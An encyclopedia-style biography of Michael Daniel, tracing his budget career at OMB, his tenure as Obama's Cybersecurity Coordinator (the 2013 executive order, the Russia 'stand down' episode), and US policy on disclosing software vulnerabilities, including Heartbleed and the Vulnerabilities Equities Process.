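# Michael Daniel: budget analyst, White House Cybersecurity Coordinator and head of the Cyber Threat Alliance

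## Education and the budget office, 1995 to 2012

J. Michael Daniel is an American cybersecurity policy specialist and the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a nonprofit association through which cybersecurity organisations share information about attackers. From 1995 to 2012 he worked at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending requests and assembles the president's budget. He then served as President Barack Obama's Cybersecurity Coordinator from June 2012 to January 2017. He joined the CTA in February 2017, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Biographical Information*, and still led it in 2026, when he published *How to create a safer cyberspace*.

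Daniel trained in public policy, not in computing. He graduated from Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School in 1992 and returned to his home city, Atlanta, to do research for the Southern Center for International Studies, a think tank. He then took a master's degree in public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School, concentrating on international affairs and security, and joined OMB after finishing it, as Eric Chabrow reported in a May 2012 profile for the trade site GovInfoSecurity. In 2001, while at OMB, he earned a master of science in national resource strategy from the Industrial College of the Armed Forces, part of the National Defense University.

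### What an OMB examiner does

OMB has around 500 staff, most of them career civil servants who stay when the presidency changes hands. Nearly half work in divisions that each follow a group of agencies. Program examiners do the detailed work there on their assigned programmes. They report to a branch chief, who reports to a deputy associate director, and political appointees hold posts only above that level. Most examiners come from public policy schools and leave after three to five years, according to *The Office of Management and Budget*, a guide by former OMB officials (Anderson, Breul and colleagues, 2024). Daniel also came from a public policy school, but he stayed 17 years.

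Each spring the OMB director sends agencies guidance on what to ask for, and in early September the agencies send in their requests. The examiner goes through a request line by line, weighing it against the president's priorities, the programme's performance and the money available. If a request leaves questions unanswered, examiners ask the agency informally or hold formal hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of OMB in Budget Development* (2025). In the 1990s, when Daniel started, the examiner chaired those hearings and then presented recommendations to senior officials, according to *Program Examiner*, an OMB job description from the Clinton years.

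In November the director takes a complete set of proposals to the president. Late that month, OMB tells each agency what it will get, a step called "passback". The figure may differ from the agency's request, and OMB may attach policy changes. An agency that objects can appeal to the examiner or branch chief, to the director and, in some cases, to the president, who settles the last disputes in December. The budget is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. Congress uses it as a starting point but does not have to adopt it.

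Examiners do not make decisions themselves, but they have influence because they write the first assessment of a programme for superiors who have far less time to study it. Daniel told TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, that the job meant becoming an expert on the programmes in one's area and then explaining them to decision makers who are not experts. He added that putting technical programmes into plain language turned out to be "highly valuable in cybersecurity".

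### From the Navy to the intelligence agencies

Daniel began in the part of OMB's National Security Division that reviewed military operations. He covered the Navy, the Marine Corps, and overseas operations such as those in Bosnia and Kosovo.

Military budgets have historically followed a different procedure. Since the 1970s, OMB's examiners have joined the Pentagon's own deliberations, in what Anderson and colleagues call a joint review, rather than receiving a complete request in September. In summer the examiners sit in on the groups that work through the main budget questions within and between the services. In the fall they hold hearings with the Pentagon's comptroller and work on the draft decisions that go to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. By the time the passback letter arrives, around Thanksgiving, the department already knows where OMB stands on most issues. An examiner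 in this division therefore spends much of the year arguing with officials while their plans can still change.

Daniel also worked as an examiner in the division's front office, supporting the deputy associate director who ran it. In September 2001 he became chief of the Intelligence Branch, which oversees the budgets of the intelligence agencies and other classified defence programmes, and he held the post until June 2012. It was a career position in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, so he stayed on when Obama succeeded George W. Bush.

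The national intelligence budget funds work at 17 agencies and organisations. Most of the money is in the Pentagon's budget, and the details are classified. OMB's examiners join the agencies' internal discussions early, much as they do with the military services. OMB also tells the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence how much of the defence total each can plan on. When the law caps that total, more money for intelligence can mean less for the armed forces. Most of this happens out of public view, but Anderson and colleagues, one of whom was deputy associate director for national security, consider OMB's role significant, partly because secrecy leaves intelligence programmes with less oversight than others get.

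Daniel took over the branch in the month of the September 11 attacks. From 2001 the intelligence agencies requested a regular budget and a separate one for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and other counterterrorism work. His branch also followed issues that involved several agencies, including counterterrorism spending, information sharing and protection, and cybersecurity. In the official biography *Michael Daniel*, the White House credited him with a key role in shaping intelligence budgets and resolving major policy issues. Outsiders have little way to check this beyond the word of people who worked with him, several of whom spoke up in 2012.

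### How cybersecurity reached his desk

Around 2004 and 2005, by Daniel's account, many intelligence agencies started asking for a lot more money for something they called "cyber". Few people in the White House understood what it was. OMB's leadership wanted to know more, and the requests went to the branch that already handled those agencies' budgets.

He told the story in 2024 on Cyber Focus, the podcast of the McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity policy centre at Auburn University. Officials from the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and elsewhere had come to brief his office, more on how intruders operate than on the budget. Daniel asked one of them whether attackers were really getting in through a hole that the government knew about and had a fix for, but that nobody had closed. The official said that was pretty much the case. Daniel remembered thinking that this was far bigger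 than a technical problem, and in the interview he called it "an economics incentive problem".

If the problem were purely technical, it would end once somebody wrote the fix. Here a fix existed but the vulnerability remained, so the explanation had to lie with the people and organisations who could have applied it and did not. Daniel similarly argued that software companies act rationally when they rush out products and neglect security, because the market pays the first firm to arrive far more than the second. He later turned this view into policy proposals at the CTA.

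Daniel described the briefing from memory some twenty years afterward, but he had voiced the opinion much earlier, in a 2014 interview with the news site Nextgov that The Fiscal Times reprinted as *The Secret Worries of the White House Cyber Czar*. He observed that attackers often use a flaw for which a patch already exists, although nobody sets out to have bad security. He concluded that "we don't really understand the underlying incentives" of businesses and individuals. By then he was drawing on psychology as well as economics. He argued that people will not invent a 15-character password unlike all their others because it is too hard, so security has to become the default and run in the background as far as possible.

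In this argument, "incentives" covers several different problems. An office may leave a patch uninstalled because testing it takes staff time, because nobody knows the vulnerable program is on the network, or because someone else would bear the damage from a break-in. Each problem needs a different remedy, and better incentives would help most with the last. The argument also doesn't apply to zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no patch because the product's maker doesn't yet know about them.

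From 2007 cybersecurity took up much more of Daniel's time. After a series of attacks on agencies' computers, the Bush administration was preparing the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative (CNCI), a programme to protect federal networks. Bush launched it with a classified directive on 8 January 2008, according to Nextgov's *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* (2009). Melissa Hathaway, a senior cybersecurity adviser to both Bush and Obama, worked closely with Daniel to create it, Chabrow reported.

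The White House's declassified summary, *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative*, describes the CNCI's twelve parts. OMB and the Department of Homeland Security led one of these, an effort to cut the number of outside connections to federal networks so that agencies could put common defences at the ones that remained. Another part deployed sensors, called EINSTEIN 2, to compare incoming traffic with the signatures of known attacks and alert analysts to matches. Its planned successor, EINSTEIN 3, was to use technology developed by the NSA to act on malicious traffic before it did harm. Other parts linked six government cyber centres and dealt with counterintelligence, supply chains, training and deterrence.

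Much of this required funding for the intelligence and defence agencies, whose budgets Daniel's branch already reviewed. The administration also judged that it required secrecy. Aftergood (2010) recounted in *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* that the Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 2008 that virtually everything about the initiative was highly classified. The White House did not release its summary until March 2010. Daniel has kept a good opinion of the CNCI, and in his 2020 testimony to Congress, *The Case for a National Cyber Director*, he listed it as the Bush administration's contribution to the foundations of federal cybersecurity policy.

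He worked on cybersecurity funding in almost every budget after 2007 and led a yearly "cross-cut" review of what federal agencies spent on it. Budgets come to OMB agency by agency, and each examiner sees only an assigned share. Money for one purpose may be spread across dozens of accounts under different names, with no official responsible for the total. A cross-cut brings those amounts together so that reviewers can look for duplication and gaps. The government acknowledged in its CNCI summary that no single person or organisation knew of all the cyber research that federal agencies were funding. Daniel also worked on performance measures, because total spending doesn't show whether networks have become safer.

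In the same years he represented OMB in the meetings where agencies worked out cybersecurity policy. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), who coordinate security policy for the president, mostly come on loan from other departments and have little background in budgets. An OMB official can tell them what a proposal would cost and whether any agency has the money for it. By 2012 Daniel had attended these meetings for about five years, and the people who ran the government's cybersecurity policy knew him well.

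### The 2012 appointment

On 17 May 2012 the White House announced that Daniel would succeed Howard Schmidt as Cybersecurity Coordinator, the NSC post that the press often calls "cyber czar". Daniel was 41 and had spent almost his whole career at the budget office. Schmidt, who was 62, had held the post since December 2009 and had previously been a police officer, chief security officer at Microsoft and a senior security executive at eBay.

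Daniel was little known in the security profession. Chabrow found that some of the best-connected people in Washington cybersecurity had never heard of him, including a long-serving chief information security officer at a federal agency. Armerding (2012) reported in *New White House cybersecurity chief largely an unknown* that Brian Krebs, a former *Washington Post* reporter who writes a widely read security blog, did not know him either. Karen Evans, who had run OMB's information technology office under Bush, saw nothing odd in this. She told Chabrow that she and other political appointees faced the public and kept career staff like Daniel out of view so that those staff could also serve the next administration. His obscurity therefore came from the job and was not evidence about his ability, though it did mean that he arrived with few contacts in the industry. The sharper dispute, over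 his lack of technical expertise, came in 2014.

People who had worked with Daniel on budgets were enthusiastic. Hathaway thought the White House had picked him for his "intimate knowledge of national security accounts", where, in her view, the government's real capabilities lay. She also had in mind the automatic cuts of up to 10 per cent that agencies faced from the following year, when somebody would have to know which programmes mattered. Patrick Gorman, a former senior intelligence official who had worked with Daniel on the CNCI and was now head of information security at Bank of America, believed that few people in government knew the whole range of cyber programmes better. General Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, praised him in Federal News Network's *White House cyber czar Howard Schmidt to retire* as a careful listener who gets quickly to the root of an issue. Daniel's branch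 reviewed the NSA's budget, so Alexander had seen his work closely but also had good reason to be courteous.

The same background worried Kyle Wagner of the technology site Gizmodo, who expected Daniel's ties to the intelligence world to influence future legislation on policing the internet. Nextgov's *New White House cyber czar brings intell chops* reported his concern in June 2012.

Daniel agreed that the choice was a surprise. In a 2013 interview in Dublin, published in The Irish Times as *Critical infrastructure a key issue for US cybersecurity chief*, he said his favourite headline from those weeks was "Who is Michael Daniel?" He said the White House had wanted him because appointing a career official who had served presidents of both parties would show that cybersecurity was not a partisan issue, and because he knew how to get things done inside the bureaucracy.

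## White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, 2012 to 2017

On the NSC staff, Daniel reported to the president's adviser for homeland security and counterterrorism, a post Lisa Monaco held from March 2013. The White House described his job as leading the agencies in developing national cybersecurity policy and overseeing how they carried it out. His oversight was limited because he could not give an agency orders or move its money.

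Daniel could, however, call meetings, as NSC staff members at the time chaired committees of officials from the departments, usually at assistant-secretary level, who worked out policy on a subject. Disputes they could not settle went to a committee of deputy secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. The chair set the agenda and chose when to send a dispute upward. That gave Daniel some influence, since most officials would rather settle than trouble their superiors, but a department willing to appeal could hold out against him. He called this the classic bureaucratic problem of "You're not the boss of me" in The Cipher Brief's 2020 interview *A Cyber Leader for Today*.

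Daniel chaired three of these groups, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's biography. One was the Cyber Response Group, where agencies drew up possible responses to serious intrusions. He followed a strategy that aimed to raise defences in government and the private sector, deter and disrupt attacks on the United States and its allies, and improve response to incidents and recovery from them. Raising defences depended heavily on companies, which own most of the networks. Deterrence needed prosecutors, diplomats, the Treasury and the military, and a good response required agencies to know beforehand who would do what.

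### The dispute over technical expertise

In August 2014 Daniel told GovInfoSecurity that the coordinator did not have to be a programmer and that too much technical detail could distract from the broader strategic picture. Timothy B. Lee of the news site Vox treated this as bragging about a lack of expertise. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked people to imagine an attorney general who boasted of having no legal experience.

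The serious argument behind the mockery is that an adviser who cannot judge a technical claim has to rely on whoever briefs him, and the agencies briefing Daniel also had a stake in the decisions. If the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disagree about whether a defence will work, somebody in the White House has to be able to tell which is right.

The reply to the critics is that the coordinator could find plenty of people who understood code, but far fewer who could get rival departments to accept one policy. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber coordination urgently needed, regardless of White House titles* took this view of the post in May 2018, describing Howard Schmidt, Daniel and Daniel's successor, Rob Joyce, as "coordinators," not "commanders". Joyce had run the NSA's hacking unit and his technical skill was beyond question, but he had no more power over the agencies than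 Daniel did. That doesn't fully answer the critics, who were concerned about the quality of the coordinator's judgement. Daniel put the point more carefully in 2020, telling The Cipher Brief that people who understand code are "absolutely crucial" but that cybersecurity also needs psychology and other disciplines.

### The 2013 order and the NIST framework

When Daniel arrived, the administration was trying to get a cybersecurity bill through Congress. Opponents in the Senate blocked it in August 2012 and again in November, so Obama used his own authority and signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. The order dealt with critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, banks, water systems and other assets whose failure would do serious national harm.

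The order required agencies to give companies more unclassified threat reports, and to deliver them faster. DHS had to identify the infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a year to produce a framework for reducing cyber risk. The order could not give agencies powers that Congress had not granted, or shield companies from lawsuits over the information they shared.

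NIST developed the Cybersecurity Framework with industry and published it on 12 February 2014. It groups security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation describes its current and target practices under each function, then plans how to close the gap. The framework was voluntary for companies, but President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in May 2017.

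FCW's *Federal 100*, an annual list of influential people in federal technology, credited Daniel in March 2014 with helping to complete the order and then promoting it around the country. It also noted his involvement in NIST's guidance. There is less public evidence of his personal contribution to most of the later measures. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's biography, he helped develop more than half a dozen presidential guidance documents, but it doesn't list them or identify who wrote what.

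### Sony and the sanctions order

In November 2014 intruders wiped computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment and began publishing its emails and unreleased films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. The FBI publicly blamed the North Korean government on 19 December. On 2 January 2015 Obama ordered sanctions, and the Treasury applied them to three North Korean organisations and ten individuals.

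Daniel played a lead role in crafting the response, according to the committee's biography. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, later told senators that the Cyber Response Group customarily looked at options after such incidents, and gave Sony as an example.

The January sanctions covered only North Korea. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed Executive Order 13694, which let the Treasury freeze the US assets of people abroad who carried out or supported certain serious cyberattacks. These included attacks on critical infrastructure, major disruption of computer networks, and large thefts of trade secrets or financial data for profit. The government could now punish hackers it had no prospect of arresting, but it did not use the order until the end of 2016.

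### The personnel records and the deal with China

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring records, disclosed that intruders had taken the personnel files of about 4.2 million current and former employees. In July it added that they had also taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including material applicants had supplied to get security clearances.

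James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the administration did not formally accuse Beijing or impose sanctions for the theft, and concentrated on defence. The federal chief information officer at OMB gave agencies 30 days to patch critical flaws, cut the number of users with special privileges and require stronger log-ins. Governments, including the United States, routinely spy on one another's officials, so a public punishment would have been awkward to justify. The Sony attack was different because Sony was a private company, and its attackers had destroyed data and tried to suppress a film.

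The agreement that Obama and President Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015 made the same distinction. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold regular ministerial talks. The agreement did not prohibit spying for national security, so it would not have covered the OPM theft.

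Daniel helped negotiate these commitments, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Their effect is uncertain. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had dropped sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long hacking campaign against companies, and Justice Department officials accused China of breaking its promise.

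### The information-sharing law and the incident directive

Congress provided the legal protection that the 2013 order could not. Obama signed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act on 18 December 2015 as part of a large spending bill. It allows companies to share technical signs of an attack with one another and with the government, and protects them from lawsuits when they follow its rules. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law, which mattered to competitors who feared that co-operation might look like collusion. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct bearing on the threat. Civil liberties groups thought this requirement too weak and opposed the bill as a surveillance measure. According to the committee's biography, Daniel worked with members of Congress and their staff to pass cybersecurity legislation.

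Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Obama issued on 26 July 2016, divided the work of responding to an attack. The FBI leads on investigating and pursuing the attackers, DHS helps victims repair and protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combines what the agencies know. For a significant incident, the agencies form a temporary group to run operations. The directive also made the Cyber Response Group, chaired by the Cybersecurity Coordinator, responsible for co-ordinating national policy on such incidents. Within weeks, the White House was handling the most serious cyber incident of Daniel's time there largely outside that group.

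### Russia and the 2016 election

Daniel learned from the *Washington Post* on 14 June 2016 that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee (DNC). He was not surprised, because foreign spies had targeted presidential campaigns before, according to the third volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. He checked that the FBI was working with the DNC and otherwise considered the matter the bureau's responsibility.

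Then the stolen documents began to appear online, and some states reported intrusions into their election systems. In his written testimony to the committee, *Responding to Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Daniel (2018) recalled that by late June or early July "we realized" that Russia was doing more than gathering intelligence. But the committee found that in mid-July most policymakers and intelligence agencies still did not believe that Russia was running a campaign to influence the election. They became alarmed because of secret intelligence that the CIA director, John Brennan, delivered orally to a handful of senior people. Daniel was not in that group and did not see the intelligence until after the election.

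One of the two things his staff worked on was protecting the vote. They judged that Russia probably would not try to change the result by altering votes. To do that, it would have had to pick the close precincts months ahead, get into the machines unseen, switch enough votes to matter but too few to notice, and escape detection in any audit. Undermining confidence in the election was much easier. The weak points for that purpose were the systems connected to the public internet: voter registration databases, the reporting of vote totals and the media's election-night coverage. DHS offered help to the states, which run elections, and by October the White House was preparing a response plan for election day.

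Daniel's other task was to find ways to punish Russia. A restricted version of the Cyber Response Group collected diplomatic, intelligence, law enforcement, economic and cyber options, ranging from low-risk steps with little effect to riskier ones with more. In his testimony, Daniel gave only these categories because the options were still classified. In their book *Russian Roulette* (2018), Michael Isikoff and David Corn reported specific proposals to take down the websites that were publishing the stolen emails, flood Russian news sites with traffic and disrupt the networks of Russia's intelligence services.

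In the summer of 2016, Daniel's superiors ordered him to "stand down" on the cyber response to Russia. The book describes him passing on the order at a staff meeting, where an incredulous aide, Daniel Prieto, asked why. Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, read the passage to him at the committee's hearing on 20 June 2018. Daniel called it "an accurate rendering of the conversation at the staff meeting", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Obama Cyber Chief Confirms 'Stand Down' Order Against Russian Cyberattacks* (2018). He added that the White House wanted fewer people working on the options, but that not all activity had ceased. His team had turned to helping the states, watching the Russians and planning for election day. When Risch asked again whether he had received an order to stand down on the cyber response, Daniel replied that those actions "were put on the back burner,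 yes".

Isikoff wrote in a news report carried by the Kyiv Post that this was Daniel's first public confirmation of the episode. Some coverage overstated what he had confirmed. The Washington Examiner's *Obama's cybersecurity coordinator confirms Susan Rice ordered him to 'stand down'* said he had confirmed a conversation with Rice, but in the exchange with Risch he confirmed only what he had told his own staff. In a closed session the same day, he told senators that "we basically put other activities on hold". His written testimony mentions none of this and describes the work on options as running through the normal process from the end of July until January 2017, which is hard to reconcile with his answers to Risch.

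The order is better established than the reason for it. According to the book, as quoted in Hot Air's *Obama cyber chief* (2018), the instruction came from Rice and Monaco, who feared that a leak of the options would force Obama to act. In Prieto's words, they "didn't want to box the president in". Rice gave the senators a more procedural explanation. Monaco had asked Daniel's team in June to look at options, and in late August Rice discovered that he had circulated a list widely, including "to a bunch of people who had no business seeing them". Meanwhile, she was running a separate group of cabinet-level officials so secret that Daniel did not know about it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the instructions were consistent with her wish to keep the circle extremely small. The two explanations are compatible, since a list is more likely to leak when many people have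 seen it.

The government kept preparing a response despite the order and Daniel's exclusion. Rice testified that agencies continued to develop options through the autumn so that they could act quickly if Russia did more. But the committee found that the extreme secrecy made complex options harder to prepare. Rice's group did not include the defence, state and treasury departments until early September, and it left out both Daniel and the NSC's senior director for Russia.

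Before the election, the administration chose to warn Russia rather than punish it. Obama confronted President Vladimir Putin in China on 5 September, and on 7 October US officials publicly accused Russia of directing the email thefts. Daniel testified that senior officials were worried about escalation and did not want to help Russia by undermining confidence in the vote themselves. On 29 December Obama amended the 2015 sanctions order to cover election interference and used it against nine Russian individuals and organisations, including two intelligence services. The State Department expelled 35 Russian officials.

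Rice believed that the earlier warnings had some deterrent effect. The committee was less sure, because Russian officers kept probing county election websites in October and sent more than 100 malicious emails to Florida election officials and organisations days before the vote. Risch and four other Republican senators called the administration's response "inept". Victoria Nuland, formerly the State Department's senior official for Europe, testified alongside Daniel that Putin had expected countermeasures and, when none came, felt he could "keep pushing". It is impossible to know whether Daniel's options would have stopped him. Brennan told the committee that he was not very confident that any particular step would help, and others feared that retaliation would provoke an attack on the voting systems themselves.

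The Washington Times (2018) reported that Daniel told the senators Russia had probably scanned election systems in all 50 states, more than double the number DHS had given. The committee's first volume, published in July 2019, supported his assessment.

### From coordinator to National Cyber Director

Joyce took over from Daniel after the change of administration in 2017. In May 2018, as Joyce was leaving, Trump's new national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the post on the grounds that other NSC staff already did the work. *Keeping the Role of the White House Cyber Security Coordinator in Perspective*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, defended the decision. It argued that the 2016 directive already gave the main jobs in an incident to DHS, the FBI and the intelligence director's office. It also argued that the government would do better to give each department's technology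 chief a budget and direct access to the secretary than to keep "a visible cyber figurehead in the White House".

By 2020 Daniel was arguing, in an interview with The Cipher Brief, that even his old post had been too weak. He wanted a permanent National Cyber Director who would leave operations to the agencies and focus on strategy, combining diplomatic, economic, intelligence, military and law enforcement tools. The director would also make sure presidents knew the cybersecurity consequences of their decisions, even if they then chose to accept the risk, and would deal with counterparts in allied governments. But Daniel also said that government priorities had changed little between Obama and Trump. If so, losing the coordinator did fairly little harm to policy, and the case for a director rests more on settling disputes between agencies than on choosing better goals.

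Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the defence authorisation act for 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto. The director needs Senate confirmation, has a separate office and staff within the Executive Office of the President, and reviews agencies' budget proposals for consistency with national cyber policy. This review resembles the yearly spending review Daniel ran at OMB, but it is set out in statute. The director can advise an agency that its budget falls short but cannot command it. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, became the first director in 2021.

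The post changed hands again when Sean Cairncross left in November 2026. Trump first chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead the office, as the White House announced in *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Within days he decided to nominate her for the permanent job. Geller (2026) explained in *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director* that a nominee cannot also hold the job in an acting capacity. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, therefore took on the additional job of acting director until the Senate votes on Davies.

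## Deciding which software flaws to disclose, 2014 to 2017 and after

As coordinator, Daniel also dealt with a dispute between agencies over zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to a product's maker. A government that finds one can tell the maker, who writes a patch that protects everyone who installs it. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign spies, terrorists or criminals, but then everyone else who runs the software stays exposed to anyone who finds the same flaw. The government can't protect only its friends, because the same patch works for American hospitals and foreign ministries.

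The US government decides whether to disclose software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is Washington's word for the interests an agency has at stake. In *After the Flood*, an article he wrote with the Columbia University researcher Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) recalled that even the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

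### How the process began and lapsed

The VEP grew out of the CNCI, the 2008 programme Daniel had worked on at OMB. Bush's directive required several departments to plan how offensive cyber capabilities could help defend government systems. The planners saw that attackers and defenders inside the government could have opposite interests in the same flaw, and they recommended a procedure for weighing those interests. *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schwartz and Knake, 2016) traced this history from documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had obtained by suing the government. Schwartz and Knake had both worked on cybersecurity policy for the NSC.

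The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) led the working group that wrote the rules. The group included the CIA, the FBI and the departments of State, Justice, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The final document is dated 16 February 2010.

Under these rules, an agency that found a new flaw reported it to a secretariat in the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, and recommended disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat had one business day to notify the other agencies, which had five days to say whether either choice would affect their work. Kim Zetter, a journalist who covers cybersecurity, described these deadlines in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Experts from the agencies concerned then tried to reach a consensus. If they could not, the Equities Review Board decided by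 majority vote, and an agency that lost could appeal.

When the board voted to disclose a flaw, the agency that had found it had seven business days to do so. If the board kept a flaw secret, it reviewed the decision each year. If the government learned that criminals or a foreign state were exploiting the flaw, the board had one business day to reconsider. The board could also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how agencies used the flaw.

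The rules exempted flaws from this review if the government had found them before February 2010 or in open, unclassified research. They also exempted flaws that came from foreign governments under certain agreements, or from sellers who required a non-disclosure agreement. A seller wants such an agreement so that it can sell the same flaw to other customers. This last exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers may already have, which are among the riskiest to leave unpatched.

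Agencies neglected the procedure for its first few years. Daniel told WIRED in November 2014 that disclosure had been the default since 2010 but that agencies had not followed the policy "to the full degree" they should have. He thought they had probably been disclosing flaws but not keeping one another properly informed. About a decade later, he told Zetter more bluntly that in the early years the NSA reviewed its own discoveries internally and the NSC had no "robust process" to involve everyone else.

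Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 drew attention to the government's purchase and use of zero-day vulnerabilities. That December, a review group appointed by Obama recommended that the NSC staff manage decisions about them. The group said the government should get flaws patched quickly and use one only "in rare instances", briefly, for high-priority intelligence and after a senior review. By January 2014 the White House had settled on a bias towards disclosing flaws, with an exception for a clear national security or law enforcement need. The public learned of this policy in April because of the Heartbleed flaw.

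### Heartbleed and Daniel's nine questions

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt traffic with their visitors. One OpenSSL feature lets a computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer then sends the message back. From 2012, OpenSSL failed to check the stated length, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the website's secret keys.

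Researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014. Within days Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. ODNI denied this and said the government would have disclosed such a severe flaw. It also revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws.

Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website dated 28 April, repeated that the government had not known about the flaw. He wrote that disclosure was clearly in the national interest "in the majority of cases", since the economy and the military both depend on a secure internet. He rejected a "huge stockpile" of secret flaws but would not give them up completely, because one might help to stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, or uncover worse flaws that other hackers were using. He wrote that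 there were "no hard and fast rules" and listed nine things he wanted to know when an agency proposed to withhold a flaw temporarily.

If the NSA had found a flaw like Heartbleed before anyone else, the answers to Daniel's questions would be roughly as follows. Several come from Route Fifty's article *Would the government have told us about Heartbleed?*, which applied his criteria to the real case.

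| Daniel's question, in paraphrase | Answer for a flaw like Heartbleed | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do core internet systems, other critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems use the product? | Very widely, including for online commerce | Disclosure |
| Is there a significant risk if nobody patches it? | Yes, servers can leak passwords and keys | Disclosure |
| How much harm could a hostile state or criminal group do if it knew? | A great deal, including theft of personal and financial data | Disclosure |
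| Would the government probably notice someone else exploiting it? | Perhaps, since an attacker needs many connections, which may show up in activity logs | Unclear |
| How badly does the government need the intelligence it expects to get? | It depends on the target, but so common a flaw could open many | Possibly keeping |
| Can it get that intelligence another way? | It depends on the target | Keeping, if there is no other way |
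| Could it use the flaw briefly and then disclose it? | Yes | Keeping for a short time |
| How likely is someone else to find it? | Likely, because anyone can read OpenSSL's code | Disclosure |
| Can a patch or some other measure deal with it? | Yes, though replacing the software everywhere takes time | Disclosure |

Most of the answers favour disclosure, but Daniel did not propose deciding by counting them. If the flaw gave the NSA its only view of a group preparing an attack, that could outweigh everything else for a few weeks. Keeping the flaw secret for those weeks would still be risky. Researchers at Google and at the security firm Codenomicon both found Heartbleed, and criminals could have found it too.

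Route Fifty judged Heartbleed a good candidate for disclosure but took Daniel to mean that the government might have kept it secret. Daniel had been writing about vulnerabilities in general when he said the government might withhold some, and ODNI had said it would have disclosed Heartbleed.

The questions about risk are also hard to answer. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the danger of many flaws in its own products, and she doubted that the government could do better. Microsoft may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or banking machines.

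### Criticism and the 2016 proposals

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, responded on the day Daniel's post appeared. In *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, Goldsmith (2014) wrote that the policy fell short of the review group's advice, because disclosing flaws in "the majority of cases" is a much weaker commitment than withholding them only in rare ones. He also noted that Daniel had promised a high-level process involving several agencies, but had not promised that senior officials from every relevant department would take part. Based on the post alone, the intelligence agencies might have been deciding among themselves.

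The second concern looks weaker now, because the board's members include the State, Energy and Homeland Security departments. On the first, the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, said in November 2014 that his agency shared more of the flaws it found than it withheld, "by orders of magnitude". The government later said it had disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws that went through the VEP. That would make withholding fairly rare, but the percentage leaves out exempt flaws and gives trivial and grave flaws equal weight. Goldsmith himself considered the review group's rule too simple. He called Daniel's statement admirable and believed that no other country had published as much about its policy.

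Without the underlying numbers, outsiders could not check the percentage. Daniel defended the secrecy by arguing that exposing too much could make it impossible to collect intelligence. That is a good reason to hide an individual flaw, since a target who learns of it can close the hole, but a much weaker reason to hide a yearly total. Schwartz and Knake argued that totals would not reveal how agencies find or use flaws, and pointed out that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had announced that it disclosed 20 flaws in the first quarter of 2016. Secrecy may also have made the NSA look worse than it was. In August 2016 Healey asked an audience at the Defcon hacker conference to guess the size of the agency's stockpile, and most people raised their hands for hundreds. He then set out to correct them, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016), though he too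 had only the information he could gather from outside.

Schwartz and Knake worried most that the process had little force. It rested on an agreement between agencies, with few consequences for one that stayed away, and it had already lapsed once. Daniel had phrased his questions as things he personally wanted to know, so they did not necessarily bind anyone else. Flaws differ so much that a rigid rule would sometimes lead to a bad decision, which favours the looser arrangement. Schwartz and Knake accepted this and believed that the revived process was working well, but they thought the president could set fixed criteria and still leave room for judgement.

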